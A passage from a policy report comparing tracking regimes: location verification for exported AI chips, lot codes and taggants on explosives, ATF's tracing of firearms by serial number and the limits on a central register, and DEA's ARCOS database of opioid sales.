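No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, could pass that test with a server in Singapore. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, could not reply in less than about 25 milliseconds. A chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the reply arrive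 sooner than the speed of light allows.

The method fails if someone copies the key out of the chip and puts it in another device near the server. If a chip doesn't reply, the result is ambiguous, since the chip may be in China, in storage or broken. The method also doesn't identify the user, so it can't detect a Chinese company renting computing time in Malaysia on chips that are where the records place them.

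Even so, the method would have helped against the alleged scheme in New York, because a replica server has no working chip to sign a reply. It would also help in the invented case of Johor Compute, where BIS's monthly reports could not reveal a secret resale of 128 chips. With location checks, BIS could see that those chips had stopped replying or were replying too slowly, and could ask Johor Compute about them.

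### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) would make some form of location verification compulsory. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require it on advanced chips before export.

The bill as introduced would also require companies with an export licence or other authorisation to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was not at its declared location, had gone to a different user or had been the target of tampering. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require licence holders to supply the information.

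Such a record would go further than BIS's existing reports because it would track the current holder as well as the last purchaser. Commerce could check the location against the chip's replies, but it would still depend largely on companies for the end user's name. The bill allowed but did not require Commerce to keep the record, so a department with other priorities could decide not to create it.

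By early November 2026, the Senate had put the measure in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed had agreed to include it in the final package. Congress had not yet released or passed that package, but the measure's chances were good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

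The wording may also have changed. Eastland describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring could be much weaker than a signed and timed reply. If Commerce accepted a customer's own stock count, Company-1 might have passed. The strength of the requirement will depend largely on the final text and the rules Commerce writes under it.

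### Objections from chipmakers

Supporters of the bill want a way to check the paperwork without relying on the buyer's honesty. Senator Elizabeth Warren said chips leaving the United States should carry a tag that shows which country they go to. Chipmakers have raised several objections.

An industry group that includes Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since weakened that argument. In the week of Eastland's report, it announced a new requirement for customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. They will have to install Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can show US officials where the processors are during an audit. Nvidia evidently thinks tracking works with customers who cooperate. Tracking is harder when the owner is trying to defeat it, and a front company like Janford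 would not have been a neocloud customer.

Nvidia objects that attackers could exploit any control built into its chips, and in August 2025 it argued publicly against backdoors and kill switches for that reason. Supporters of location checks can reply that a chip needs only to sign a number to prove its location, so nobody has to be able to read its work or switch it off. That answers the worry about kill switches, but the code that handles the signing key could still contain flaws. The bill as introduced also called for a study of further security mechanisms, so chipmakers have some reason to fear that more requirements would follow location checks.

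The privacy objection to the checks is that a list of every chip's location would reveal how much computing each customer has and where. A test showing only that a chip is within 300 kilometres of Singapore reveals less than an address does, and Commerce could choose to ask for a more precise location only if the test fails. The confidentiality rules in the Export Control Reform Act would probably protect whatever companies had to report, though not from a hacker or a careless official.

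Chipmakers also worry that tracking could hurt sales. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and cited American calls for tracking. Lawful buyers elsewhere might also prefer chips that don't send data to a foreign government. This objection is weaker for the most advanced chips, because few buyers have a good alternative to American ones.

### Paying people to report false records

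Someone who took part in a sale may know that a record is false long before an inspector does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would reward people who report export violations to BIS and protect them from retaliation. As introduced, the bill offered them 10% to 30% of the fines collected.

Both the New York and the Houston schemes needed many people. Brokers, executives and warehouse workers could all have seen that the papers were wrong, and the worker in New Jersey talked once investigators arrived. An insider can also reveal what a location check would miss, such as who is behind a front company or who is using rented chips. But the reward depends on a fine, and BIS may struggle to collect one from a company with no assets in the United States.

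## Explosives: lot codes and records kept by each seller

In the United States, commercial explosives carry lot codes instead of serial numbers, so a trace can end in a list of buyers rather than a single buyer. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department, regulates the explosives trade under a 1970 law. As with AI chips, the sellers hold most of the records. But every company that makes, imports or deals in explosives needs a federal licence and must log the codes on what it sells. Each code identifies the plant and shift that produced the explosives, which is more specific than the product version given in BIS's monthly reports on AI chips.

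### Marks and sales records

*Conduct of Business or Operations*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires explosives makers to put their name and the place, date and shift of manufacture on each cartridge, bag or other immediate container, and on any outer packaging. If ATF approves, a maker can use a code instead of printing everything in full. A 2005 rule in the Federal Register gives an example from the Institute of Makers of Explosives, a trade association, in which 30SE97A1 means 30 September 1997, plant A, first shift. ATF pointed out that this code was not enough for a trace because it left out the maker's name.

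Blasting caps, the small devices that set off a larger charge, need marks only on their packaging, so an investigator may find no mark to trace on a loose cap.

The 2005 rule extended marking to imports. The trade association had told ATF that companies distributed about two million unmarked boosters (charges that help a cap set off a larger explosive) in the United States by the end of 1999. Importers now have to add their own name and address, so that a trace begins with a company subject to US law. The association had suggested that importers report foreign makers' marks to ATF, which could keep the reports on file and use them to look up the importer. ATF rejected this central file as more work for everyone and less reliable, because one mistake on a form could make a trace impossible.

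eCFR's *Records and Reports* also requires sellers to log each sale to another licensed company or permit holder, normally by the end of the next business day. The entry gives the date, the maker's marks, the quantity, a description and the buyer's licence or permit number. Sellers must keep the records for five years and let ATF inspect them, and knowingly making a false entry is illegal. A business that closes without a successor must send its records to ATF within 30 days.

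Buyers must give the seller proof of their licence or permit, and most must also state what the explosives are for. They record the lot codes of the explosives they acquire, but their daily storage records need to show only totals for each maker or brand. A quarry might therefore discover that ten cartridges are missing without knowing which codes were on them.

### From a code to a list of buyers

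An investigator who finds a cartridge should request a trace from ATF's US Bomb Data Center in Alabama rather than telephone the maker. ATF's *Explosives Tracing*, a guide updated in January 2026, warns that makers will refer callers to the centre. It accepts requests from federal, state, county, local and foreign law enforcement agencies. On the request form, the investigator gives the case number, the maker, the product and its size, and where it was found. The form describes the date-shift code or lot number as "very important", though photographs can help if the markings are missing.

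The centre asks the maker which distributors bought explosives with that code. It then asks those distributors which dealers they supplied, and asks the dealers which customers bought the explosives. The result is a list of the last legal purchasers of that lot.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported in *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998) that markings and sales records helped ATF carry out 240 traces in 1995. The figure does not show how many of those traces identified the last purchaser.

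Suppose Redbud Explosives, an invented company, makes 20,000 cartridges in one shift and marks them all 14SE26B2. It packs them into 200 cases of 100 and sells them to two distributors, which supply six dealers. The dealers sell the cartridges to 40 mines, quarries and builders. In November, police find one of the cartridges in an abandoned car. ATF has to ask nine companies about the code, and their records list 40 possible buyers.

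Finer codes would change the result:

| Cartridges sharing a code | Codes per shift | Companies ATF must ask | Names returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole shift | 1 | 9 | 40 |
| One case of 100 | 200 | 3 | 1, if the dealer sells the case whole |
| None | 20,000 | 3 | 1 |

The case code would have to be marked on each cartridge, because a loose cartridge is no longer with its case. If a dealer had split the case among four customers, the trace would return four names.

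Police can also shorten the list of 40 without better codes. They can rule out anyone who took delivery after the cartridge was found, and ask the others to count their stock. If a quarry bought 5,000 of the cartridges and a builder bought 50, the quarry is the more likely source, other things being equal. But if the builder kept them in an unlocked shed, a thief may well have taken the cartridge from there instead.

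The list could also grow if one dealer had left the codes out of its log, because ATF would have to consider all of that dealer's customers who bought that type of cartridge at around the right time. In the debate over the 2005 rule, the fireworks companies' trade association asked for similarly limited logs, showing only the number and size of shells, because one display can combine shells of many sizes and production dates. ATF refused because it would then be difficult or impossible to trace a shell beyond its maker or importer.

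### What sellers need not disclose

Sellers don't have to report most explosives sales to ATF. The main exception is sales to buyers with a limited permit, who may receive up to six deliveries a year within their own state. The seller must mail ATF a form for each of these sales, according to the eCFR. ATF therefore has a small central file of occasional buyers, while sellers keep the records of larger buyers.

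ATF says it is the only federal agency authorised to see the companies' records. Other agencies can request a trace and receive the result, but they can't use this service to browse a dealer's customer list. Rivals and journalists can't request traces through it.

The sample sales log in ATF's *Recordkeeping Requirements for Dealers of Explosive Materials* has no column for price. But a dealer may use invoices as its permanent record, so an inspector could still see what customers paid.

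The system is worse at hiding the query. In the Redbud example, nine companies learn that ATF is tracing 14SE26B2, and any of them could warn a customer. The trace also gives police the names of at least 39 buyers who may have had nothing to do with the crime. If each case of explosives had its own code, ATF would need to approach only three companies and would usually learn one buyer's name. Finer codes can therefore help the investigator and protect lawful buyers' privacy.

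### The price of a finer code

Printing a mark is cheap. The makers' association estimated the cost at between 0.2 cents and 1 cent per pound of explosive, according to the Federal Register. If Redbud's cartridges weigh half a pound each, marking the whole shift's output would cost between $20 and $100.

That estimate was for the existing kind of mark, which can stay the same all shift. To give each case its own code, Redbud would have to change the mark 200 times and record which distributor received each case. A dealer selling five cases would have to log five codes instead of one. Scanners could do most of this work, but every company in the chain would need equipment to read the codes and software to store them. A small dealer with a paper logbook would probably find the change harder than Redbud.

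### Codes meant to survive a blast

Printed marks are most useful on explosives that have not gone off, although marks on packaging sometimes survive a blast. Taggants are coded materials that makers mix into the explosive so that investigators can find them in the debris. The American company 3M developed the type with the longest record of use, a plastic particle about a millimetre across. The order of its coloured layers forms the code. In the version that ATF tested, one outer layer responded to a magnet and another glowed under ultraviolet light, which made the particles easier to find.

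From 1977 to 1980, the Aerospace Corporation ran a trial for ATF in which four manufacturers added these particles to 6.4 million pounds of packaged explosives, according to an interim report by the National Academies. The trial covered manufacture, record-keeping and the recovery of particles after a blast. Blasters and miners used the tagged explosives in their normal work.

In 1980, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that taggant particles could survive typical bombings and that investigators could recover them in most cases. It expected them to help against some bombers but doubted their value against the most skilled. It also found possible safety problems when the particles were mixed with one explosive containing TNT and with one smokeless powder, a propellant for ammunition. A 1979 explosion at an Arkansas booster plant added to the worry. A lawsuit blamed taggants,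 but the parties settled and nobody established whether any were present. Congress did not require tagging, and it stopped funding ATF's research.

Investigators also need sales records to trace a buyer from taggants. In the National Academies' *Identification*, from a separate 1998 study of gunpowders, a committee rated investigators' ability to identify the last legal purchaser of a powder used in a bomb as "low" with taggants alone, "moderate" with better records alone and "high" with both. Without records, police can still use a taggant to match powder from a bomb to powder in a suspect's garage, but they have to find the suspect first.

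The same committee estimated that taggants would add 5 to 50 cents to the cost of a pound of powder if the code changed anywhere from once a year to once a day, and 12.5 to 62.5 cents if it changed every shift. These figures exclude the cost of cleaning the machinery at each change and keeping old particles out of recycled powder, which could make frequent changes much more expensive.

### The disputed Swiss results

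Switzerland has required taggants in most commercial explosives since 1980. At first, makers had to change the code for each batch. They found this too difficult, and after two years the government let each maker use one code for all its products and change it every six months or after 150 tons. That much explosive would fill about 660,000 of Redbud's half-pound cartridges, so a Swiss taggant could be far less precise than the printed code on an American cartridge.

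Swiss investigators nevertheless regard the programme as a success. They recovered taggants in 63 of the 254 bombings between 1984 and 1994, according to the National Research Council. They solved 44% of the cases with taggants (about 28 of 63), compared with 16% of the others (about 31 of 191).

The gap is large, but taggants may not have caused it. When the Swiss found no taggants, they assumed that the bomber had used an untagged explosive. The figures therefore compare different kinds of bombing, and people who use commercial explosives may be easier to catch anyway. Because of that assumption, the figures also can't be used to estimate how often investigators miss taggants that are there.

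Bombings fell during the programme, but Switzerland had also introduced exams for buyers and stricter storage rules, and the number of retailers had dropped from almost 300 to fewer than 50. Bombings also fell in neighbouring countries, and the decline was partly due to political changes in the region.

The results for black powder, an older type of gunpowder, are even harder to interpret. Only one of 61 black-powder bombings between 1989 and 1994 involved tagged powder. Tagging may have deterred bombers, but Switzerland tags only black powder for blasting, and the National Academies noted that untagged powder for sport shooting is presumably easier to get.

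American explosives makers and mining companies also objected that the Swiss experience would not carry over to the United States. Switzerland had three manufacturers, few products and no mining industry. In the United States, mines used about 90% of commercial explosives, and mining companies feared that plastic particles would contaminate what they mined.

### Whether tagging was worth its cost

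In 1998, the National Research Council concluded that tagging was technically feasible but that the government should not require it at that time, because the likely benefits did not justify the cost. The tagging particles would have added 6% to 11% to the price of a dynamite selling at $1.50 a pound. They would have added 60% to 109% to the price of the ammonium nitrate and fuel oil mixture that mines use in bulk, which sold for 15 cents a pound.

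American companies produced about 5 billion pounds of explosives in 1995. At the prices the council used, the particles alone would have cost between $450 million and $815 million a year to tag all of it. Less than 5% of production was explosives that a blasting cap can set off unaided, such as dynamite. Tagging only those would have cost at most $41 million, and probably less after discounts for large orders.

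The council thought this narrower programme more reasonable and recommended it if bombers began using such explosives more often. But in the early 1990s, commercial high explosives were the main charge in only a small share of American bombings, so most bombs would have contained no taggants. The council also recommended more research, so that a tested system would be ready if the threat grew.

### Unique marks in the European Union

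The European Union chose more precise printed marks. *Commission Directive 2008/43/EC* (2008) requires makers and importers to put a unique identification on each civil explosive and on its smallest package. The mark includes the maker's name, letters for the country, a three-digit number for the factory, a product code and a barcode or similar symbol. *Identification and Traceability of Explosives*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, links this kind of legislation to the Madrid train bombings of 2004, which killed 191 people.

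Under these rules, each of Redbud's 20,000 cartridges would have its own code and could be traced much as a firearm is traced by its serial number. Detonators normally carry individual marks too, whereas American rules allow the marks to appear only on the packaging. Items too small to mark fully can have a shorter code, and in some cases the full code appears only on a sealed package. The rules exempt explosives that arrive in pump trucks and go straight into the blast hole.

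The rules were due to start in April 2012, but associations of makers and users asked for more time to develop and test common software and scanners, Aggregates Business reported. The marking duty took effect in April 2013 and the main record-keeping duties in April 2015.

Each company keeps its own records, as in the United States, but must keep them for ten years instead of five. It must record where each item is while the company holds it and who receives it. The records must make it possible to identify the holder at any time, so they can be used to find the current holder as well as the last purchaser, at least until someone steals the explosive or secretly passes it on.

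When asked, companies must tell the authorities where an explosive came from and where it is. They must also name a person who can answer outside business hours. In the United States, ATF's tracing centre is open during weekday office hours and has a separate number for emergencies.

*Directive 2014/28/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires less of companies for explosives outside the unique-marking system. A company must name its supplier and its customer if the authorities ask, but it doesn't have to know who bought the explosive after that.

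## Firearms: tracing a serial number without a central register

Guns made or imported for sale in the United States carry serial numbers, so a trace can identify a single buyer, unlike an explosives trace by lot code. ATF handles both kinds of trace and receives more than 600,000 firearm trace requests a year. It has no general register of gun owners because Congress has barred it from creating one. Most sales records stay with the dealers, but dealers that close must send theirs to ATF, which now holds more than a billion images of these records. Gun-rights groups argue that this collection is already a register.

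### From a recovered gun to its first buyer

A trace begins when police recover a gun and send its maker's name and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia. *Firearms Data* (2016), a review by the Government Accountability Office, describes the next steps. The centre first automatically checks its own systems, which may already contain a record of the sale. If they don't, an analyst asks the maker or importer which wholesaler bought the gun, then asks the wholesaler which dealer bought it, and finally asks the dealer for the customer's name. The dealer finds the name in its sales log and in Form 4473, which the buyer fills in at the shop.

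Each company has 24 hours to answer. If a maker, a wholesaler and a dealer each take the full day, the trace takes three days.

Many large makers, importers and wholesalers use a faster method called NTC Connect, formerly Access 2000. Each company loads its sales records onto a server, which ATF searches remotely. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), ATF can search only by serial number, and the data stay in the company's custody. ATF therefore gets one answer at a time and never receives the customer list. In fiscal year 2015, ATF used this method in 130,982 of 372,992 completed traces.

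The trace usually stops at the first retail purchaser because federal law doesn't require private sellers to record a sale. If the first purchaser sells the gun to a neighbour, only that purchaser may be able to tell police where it went.

A trace can miss a later sale even when a licensed dealer made it. Suppose the first buyer sells the gun to a pawnshop, which sells it again. The pawnshop must record both transactions, but the maker's records lead to the original shop, so ATF doesn't know which pawnshop to ask. The trace therefore doesn't identify the pawnshop's customer, who is the last purchaser in dealers' records.

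### How often a trace names a purchaser

ATF (2026) puts the share of requests that produce a usable lead at roughly 75%. Its detailed counts, most of them from ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a proposed rule, fit that figure:

| Fiscal year | Traces | Traces that identified a purchaser | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 372,992 | 218,806 | 58.7% |
| 2020 | 469,842 | 333,325 | 70.9% |
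| 2021 | 528,058 | 394,658 | 74.7% |
| 2024 | 614,995 | 464,325 | 75.5% |
| 2025 | 654,879 (requests received) | 477,401 | 72.9% |

The apparent fall in 2025 may not be real, because that year's total, from ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*, counts requests received instead of traces conducted. ATF also gives a higher count of nearly 640,000 requests for 2024, which would lower that year's rate to about 73%.

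GAO's reported success rate of about 68% for 2015 includes traces that found only the retail dealer. The table's stricter measure rose by about 17 percentage points between 2015 and 2024. Some of the improvement may have come from newer guns, since records less than five years old accounted for 38% of successful traces in 2015 and 53% in 2024.

ATF says traces "often" take hours, but gives no average. It works around the clock on urgent cases, such as the 2022 shooting at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois. Police had not yet identified Robert Crimo III when ATF traced the gun left at the scene to him, and they arrested him within hours. After a mass shooting near Los Angeles in 2023, a search of California's own system found nothing on a recovered gun, but ATF identified the suspect by tracing it. ATF chose these cases to defend its tracing centre, so they may not be typical.

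In both cases the purchaser was the suspect. For guns that ATF traced between 2017 and 2021, the median time from the last known purchase to recovery was 1,293 days, about three and a half years. Many of those guns could have changed hands in the meantime.

A trace can fail because the police send too little information to identify the gun, or because someone has ground off the serial number, although ATF's specialists can sometimes recover it. It can also fail because a dealer kept poor records. ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections in 2025, and 54% found no violations. At the others, inspectors recorded 40,763 failures to keep an accurate, complete and timely log of guns acquired and sold. A missing entry could stop a trace, though one that was only made late might not.

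Very few failed traces are due to dealers destroying old records. Before August 2022, dealers could discard sales records after 20 years. In 2021, discarding under this rule was the stated reason for 1,349 (about 1%) of the 133,400 traces that did not identify a purchaser.

### Why ATF has no register of owners

The Gun Control Act of 1968 required dealers to keep sales records and open them to ATF in certain circumstances, such as a trace. Congress wanted police to be able to trace guns while the records stayed with the dealers.

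In 1978, ATF proposed that dealers report most of their transactions every quarter, without the names and addresses of retail buyers. Opponents feared that this would lead to registration. Congress responded by adding a condition, or rider, to ATF's budget that barred the agency from using the money to consolidate or centralise dealers' records. Congress later extended the rider to any portion of those records and made it permanent in the 2012 budget.

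The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 added a separate ban on new federal rules that would require dealers to transfer their required records to a government facility, or that would establish a system for registering guns, their owners or their sales. *Federal Firearms Licensee Data*, GAO's 1996 review, interprets this ban as applying only to new rules. The rider is broader because it also restricts what ATF can do with records it already has.

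Machine guns are an exception and still require federal registration under a 1934 law. After a court ruling in Texas, ATF stopped requiring registration of silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns in October 2026, according to The National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations*.

Dealers must also tell ATF when someone buys two or more handguns within five business days. In four states near the Mexican border, they must do the same for certain semiautomatic rifles. ATF considers these purchases a possible sign of trafficking, and for this kind of sale it does keep a central repository, which it can search by the buyer's name. In May 2016 the reports covered almost nine million guns.

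### Closed dealers' files

Gun dealers that close must send ATF their records within 30 days, as explosives sellers must. For gun dealers, this duty began in ATF's 1968 regulations, and Congress wrote it into the 1986 Act that also banned new registration rules. The Senate's version of that Act would have stopped ATF from keeping the files in one place or entering them into a computer, but Congress dropped that restriction.

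ATF often needs these files. Officials told GAO that in 35% to 38% of trace requests, at least one company in the gun's chain of sale had closed.

A further rider, first passed in 1996 and now permanent, bars ATF from spending money to retrieve these records electronically by name or personal identification code. ATF therefore scans paper records as images without converting them into searchable text. It also converts dealers' computer files into unsearchable images.

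Suppose ATF traces a pistol to Osage Sporting Goods, a fictional shop that closed in 2019. The wholesaler's records show that Osage received the pistol in March 2012. An analyst looks up Osage's licence number in an index, finds the batches of records from around that date and reads through them until the serial number appears. Staff sometimes have to go through thousands of pages for one trace, according to GAO.

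Searching by a buyer's name is much harder. In June 2025, ATF had about 1.3 billion images. A person who looked at one every second without stopping would need about 41 years to see them all. The files contain buyers' names, but the design makes searching for one by hand impractical.

A page can list several guns, and the same gun can appear on more than one page, so the number of images can't be used to count guns or owners. The collection is growing quickly. ATF received an average of about 6.8 million records a month in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 1.9 million at the time of GAO's review.

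### Who can request a trace and see the result

ATF may trace a gun only for a law enforcement agency conducting a genuine criminal investigation. According to ATF, more than 10,500 agencies use eTrace, its online system for trace requests. Agencies can search their past traces by serial number, type of crime or the names of people involved, and can choose to share results with other agencies that do the same. The trace database covers only guns that police have asked about, so searching it by name won't find every gun buyer.

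The Tiahrt amendments, a group of budget riders introduced in 2003 by Kansas congressman Todd Tiahrt, limit who can obtain trace data. Police and prosecutors can obtain the data and share it with each other. Foreign police can obtain it for criminal cases. Researchers, journalists and the public generally get only aggregate statistics, such as ATF's figures on the time between purchase and recovery.

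Civil litigants have less access to trace data than police do. The riders protect the data from subpoena and keep it out of evidence in civil lawsuits, except in certain proceedings that ATF brings. A city that sues a gun dealer can't use ATF's database to show how many of the dealer's guns police have recovered. The limits therefore protect sellers from lawsuits, in addition to protecting buyers' privacy.

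In a 2025 comment to ATF, the firearm industry's trade association, NSSF, supported lawful tracing but asked ATF to remind police of the limits on using and disclosing the data.

ATF can also withhold a trace result from the police who requested it. Its agents can flag a gun they have not recovered but suspect is connected to a crime. If another agency later asks for a trace, ATF alerts the agent who flagged the gun. For about 14% of the guns flagged between 2010 and 2015, the agent had asked ATF not to complete the trace, for example to protect an undercover operation.

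### What auditors found in 2016

GAO examined whether four of ATF's systems complied with the rider against centralising records. It accepted that ATF could bring some records together if a specific legal duty required it. On that basis, it found that the image files of closed dealers' records and the reports of multiple sales complied, but that ATF had broken the rider with the other two systems.

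The first involved eight companies that had used Access 2000 and then closed. From 2000, ATF kept their electronic sales records on a single ATF server, where staff could search them by serial number. Officials admitted that they could have reconfigured the server to search any field, including buyers' details. ATF deleted the records in March 2016, after GAO raised concerns.

The second was meant to trace used guns beyond their first buyer. From 2007 to 2009, inspectors near the Mexican border recorded certain guns they found in the stock or sales records of pawnshops and other used-gun dealers. They didn't record buyers' names. If police later recovered one of the guns, ATF would know which shop to ask. The list grew to 11,693 guns, and about 3% came up in a trace. ATF's lawyers, who had not reviewed the programme before it began, stopped it because no specific law or criminal investigation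 justified the collection. GAO agreed that even a list without buyers' names broke the rider.

GAO also found privacy lapses. ATF's policy was to delete buyers' names from multiple-sale reports after two years if nobody had traced the guns, but it had kept 10,041 names too long. ATF had also suspended deletions in 2011 because of requests from Congress. A software fault let any ATF agent with access to eTrace print names connected to flagged guns, and ATF kept no log to show whether anyone had misused this access.

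*GAO Report Says ATF Recordkeeping Broke Law* (2016), in the National Rifle Association magazine America's 1st Freedom, presented the review as proof that ATF had broken the law. Wally Nelson, who supervised the tracing centre from 1998 to 2005, told a House hearing in November 2026 that three GAO audits since 1996 had upheld the centre's practices (Clements, 2026, *House Republicans Warn ATF Database Could Be An Illegal Firearms Registry*). Nelson is right about the image files in the 2016 review, but not about everything ATF did with dealers' records.

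### Whether the stored files amount to a register

At the same hearing, Representative Andrew Clyde argued that the 1986 Act prohibits the database and that GAO's opinions don't have the force of law. He is right about GAO, but Congress ordered closed dealers to send their records to ATF, and it is hard to see why it would also ban ATF from holding them. Clyde would have a stronger case against how ATF stores and searches the records, which the Act doesn't settle.

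In 2026, Representative Michael Cloud and 50 other members of Congress asked for an independent investigation and for any unlawfully kept records to be destroyed. Townhall's *GOP Congressman Wants to Know Why the ATF Essentially Has a Gun* (2026) reports that ATF had confirmed holding more than 1.4 billion records. It also reports a claim by Gun Owners of America, an advocacy group, that ATF can filter the database by make and model. The claim may be partly true, since in 2016 ATF had indexed about 1% of the closed dealers' records by details such as serial number and manufacturer, but not by the buyer's name.

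AmmoLand's *AI Could Turn ATF’s 4473 Stockpile Into the Gun Registry Congress Banned* (2026) summarises a paper by Del Schlangen, who points out that image-reading AI can read names and serial numbers from a scanned form. The 41 years of looking at images could then become an ordinary computing job. The ban on electronic retrieval by name would still apply, but the format of the files would be much less of an obstacle, so buyers would be relying on ATF to obey the ban. Schlangen's argument doesn't show that ATF has run such a search.

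A list made this way would also be a poor guide to who owns guns now. It would leave out most sales by dealers still in business and all unrecorded private sales, and many of the people on it would have sold their guns or died. Gun owners could still reasonably object, because it would reveal that a named person had once bought a particular weapon.

ATF says eTrace is not a register, and Nelson told the House that the centre's staff knew and followed the legal limits. The two breaches that GAO found are better evidence of drift towards a central register than the size of the collection is. Both began as ways to trace guns more efficiently, and ATF did not remove the data until 2016.

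The limits also slow investigators down. ATF told GAO that searching the closed companies' electronic records was more efficient than using the image files. A central index of serial numbers and dealers, with no buyers' names, could speed up traces and might help identify later buyers of used guns. But GAO's view of the border programme suggests that ATF can't build one without a new law.

ATF says it can't tell exactly how useful its trace information is, because police agencies don't report the results in a standard way.

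### Proposals to discard old records

In 2022, ATF ended the 20-year limit and required dealers to keep their sales records until they closed. In May 2026, it proposed a new limit of either 20 or 30 years for most records, including the closed dealers' files. By the November hearing it had not announced a final choice.

ATF used the 2024 traces to estimate the cost:

| Limit | Successful traces lost | Share of that year's successful traces |
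|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 49,920 | 10.8% |
| 30 years | 29,377 | 6.3% |

By these figures, choosing 30 years over 20 would save 20,543 traces a year. The proposal's text gives the gain as "almost 10,000", but that is the difference between 25 and 30 years.

The immediate losses could be smaller than the table suggests. Of the traces that used records more than 20 years old, 48,319 relied on closed dealers' files. Under the proposal, ATF would keep those files for 20 or 30 years from the date it received them, not from the date of sale. If Osage sent in its records in 2019, ATF could keep the record of the 2012 sale until 2039 even under the 20-year limit.

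Gun Owners of America called the proposal a "step in the right direction" but inadequate, according to Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 563, would go further and destroy all the closed dealers' records. ATF's percentages imply that about 230,000 traces used those records in 2024, so the bill would affect several times as many traces as a 20-year limit would.

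ATF also wants to repeal a rule that broadened the definition of who needs a dealer's licence, according to CBS News' *ATF's top lawyer, who oversaw overhaul of its firearms regulations, resigns*. The rule is meant to cover online and gun-show sellers who might otherwise avoid licensing. If fewer of them need a licence, more guns could be sold without a record that ATF can use to trace them.

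## Prescription drugs: a central sales database beside records held by each company

The United States tracks prescription opioids in two ways. Manufacturers and distributors report their sales to a central repository at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Justice Department agency that polices controlled drugs. Companies also keep records of most prescription drugs, including opioids, under a law that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers. DEA's database can show how much of a drug a pharmacy bought, but not where a particular bottle went. The companies' records increasingly make it possible to trace a bottle, but they are spread across thousands of firms.

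### What companies report to DEA

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires companies to report their transactions in controlled drugs. DEA collects the reports in a database called ARCOS, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System. About 1,250 companies report more than 72 million transactions a year, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2020). The companies are manufacturers, distributors and "reverse distributors", which take back unwanted drugs and return or destroy them.

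The reports cover every drug in the two most tightly controlled categories, Schedules I and II, as well as narcotics in Schedule III, according to DEA's *Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS)*. Oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, is in Schedule II. For some less tightly controlled drugs, only manufacturers report.

Weisman (2025), in *ARCOS Reporting*, a DEA training presentation, describes the system as a ledger in which companies report the purchases and returns that add to their stock and the sales, thefts and destruction that reduce it. They also count their stock on 31 December. When one distributor sells to another, both report the sale, so DEA can compare the two reports. Its field investigators asked for about 480 such comparisons in 2018. DEA can't check the final sale this way because pharmacies don't report to ARCOS and appear in it only as customers.

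Each entry gives the registration numbers of both parties, the date, the quantity and a drug code, which identifies the company that owns the product, the drug's strength and the package size. It has no field for price, lot number or serial number. The drug code is about as precise as the SKU in BIS's monthly reports on AI chips. If police found a bottle of oxycodone, DEA could list every pharmacy that had bought that product, but could not tell which one had bought that bottle.

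ARCOS tracks drugs only as far as the pharmacy, hospital or doctor. Most information about patients is in separate databases that the states run, and DEA has to request or subpoena it under each state's rules. DEA officials told GAO that this makes cases that span several states harder. The separation also keeps patients' names out of the national database.

Companies may report their sales to DEA monthly or quarterly, and each report is due on the 15th of the month after the period ends. Under quarterly reporting, DEA might not learn of a sale on 2 January until 15 April. In April 2025 DEA asked companies to report monthly, according to training slides from DEA (2025), which would bring that date forward to 15 February. DOJ OIG's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts*, a 2019 report by the Justice Department's inspector general, had already concluded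 that DEA didn't capture enough data to detect diversion in time.

Recorded errors are rare by comparison. Weisman counted 17,181 faulty transactions from 2023 and 2024 that companies had not corrected, more than half of them with a problem in the date. At 72 million transactions a year, that is roughly one transaction in 8,000. But the count includes only entries that ARCOS could not process, so it could miss a distributor typing 500 bottles instead of 50.

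### A buyer's total without the sellers' names

Distributors must look for suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones, and report them to DEA. Such orders are hard to spot because a pharmacy may buy from several distributors, and each distributor knows only its own sales. McKesson's chief executive told a House subcommittee in 2018 that "only DEA has visibility over the entire landscape".

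DEA began to share some of that information in February 2018 through a lookup tool that showed how many suppliers had recently sold a drug to a prospective customer. DEA (2018) suggested that a large number of suppliers might be a "red flag". LexBlog's *DEA gives wholesalers access to some ARCOS data but not quantities purchased* (2018) called the tool "underwhelming" because a distributor couldn't see how much the customer had bought. A pharmacy with five suppliers might be buying very little from each.

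That October, Congress passed the SUPPORT Act, a broad law on the opioid epidemic. Under the text on govinfo, at least once a quarter the government must show manufacturers and distributors how many distributors supply each pharmacy or practitioner and the total quantity of each type of opioid supplied. DEA added quantities to the tool in February 2019. A distributor now enters a customer's registration number and selects a drug. The tool shows the number of suppliers and the amount the customer ordered over the past six months, but not the suppliers' names.

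Suppose a pharmacy called Larkspur buys oxycodone tablets from three distributors. Similar pharmacies buy about 10,000 tablets a month from all their suppliers combined. Each distributor sends Larkspur 9,000 a month and would question an order above 12,000.

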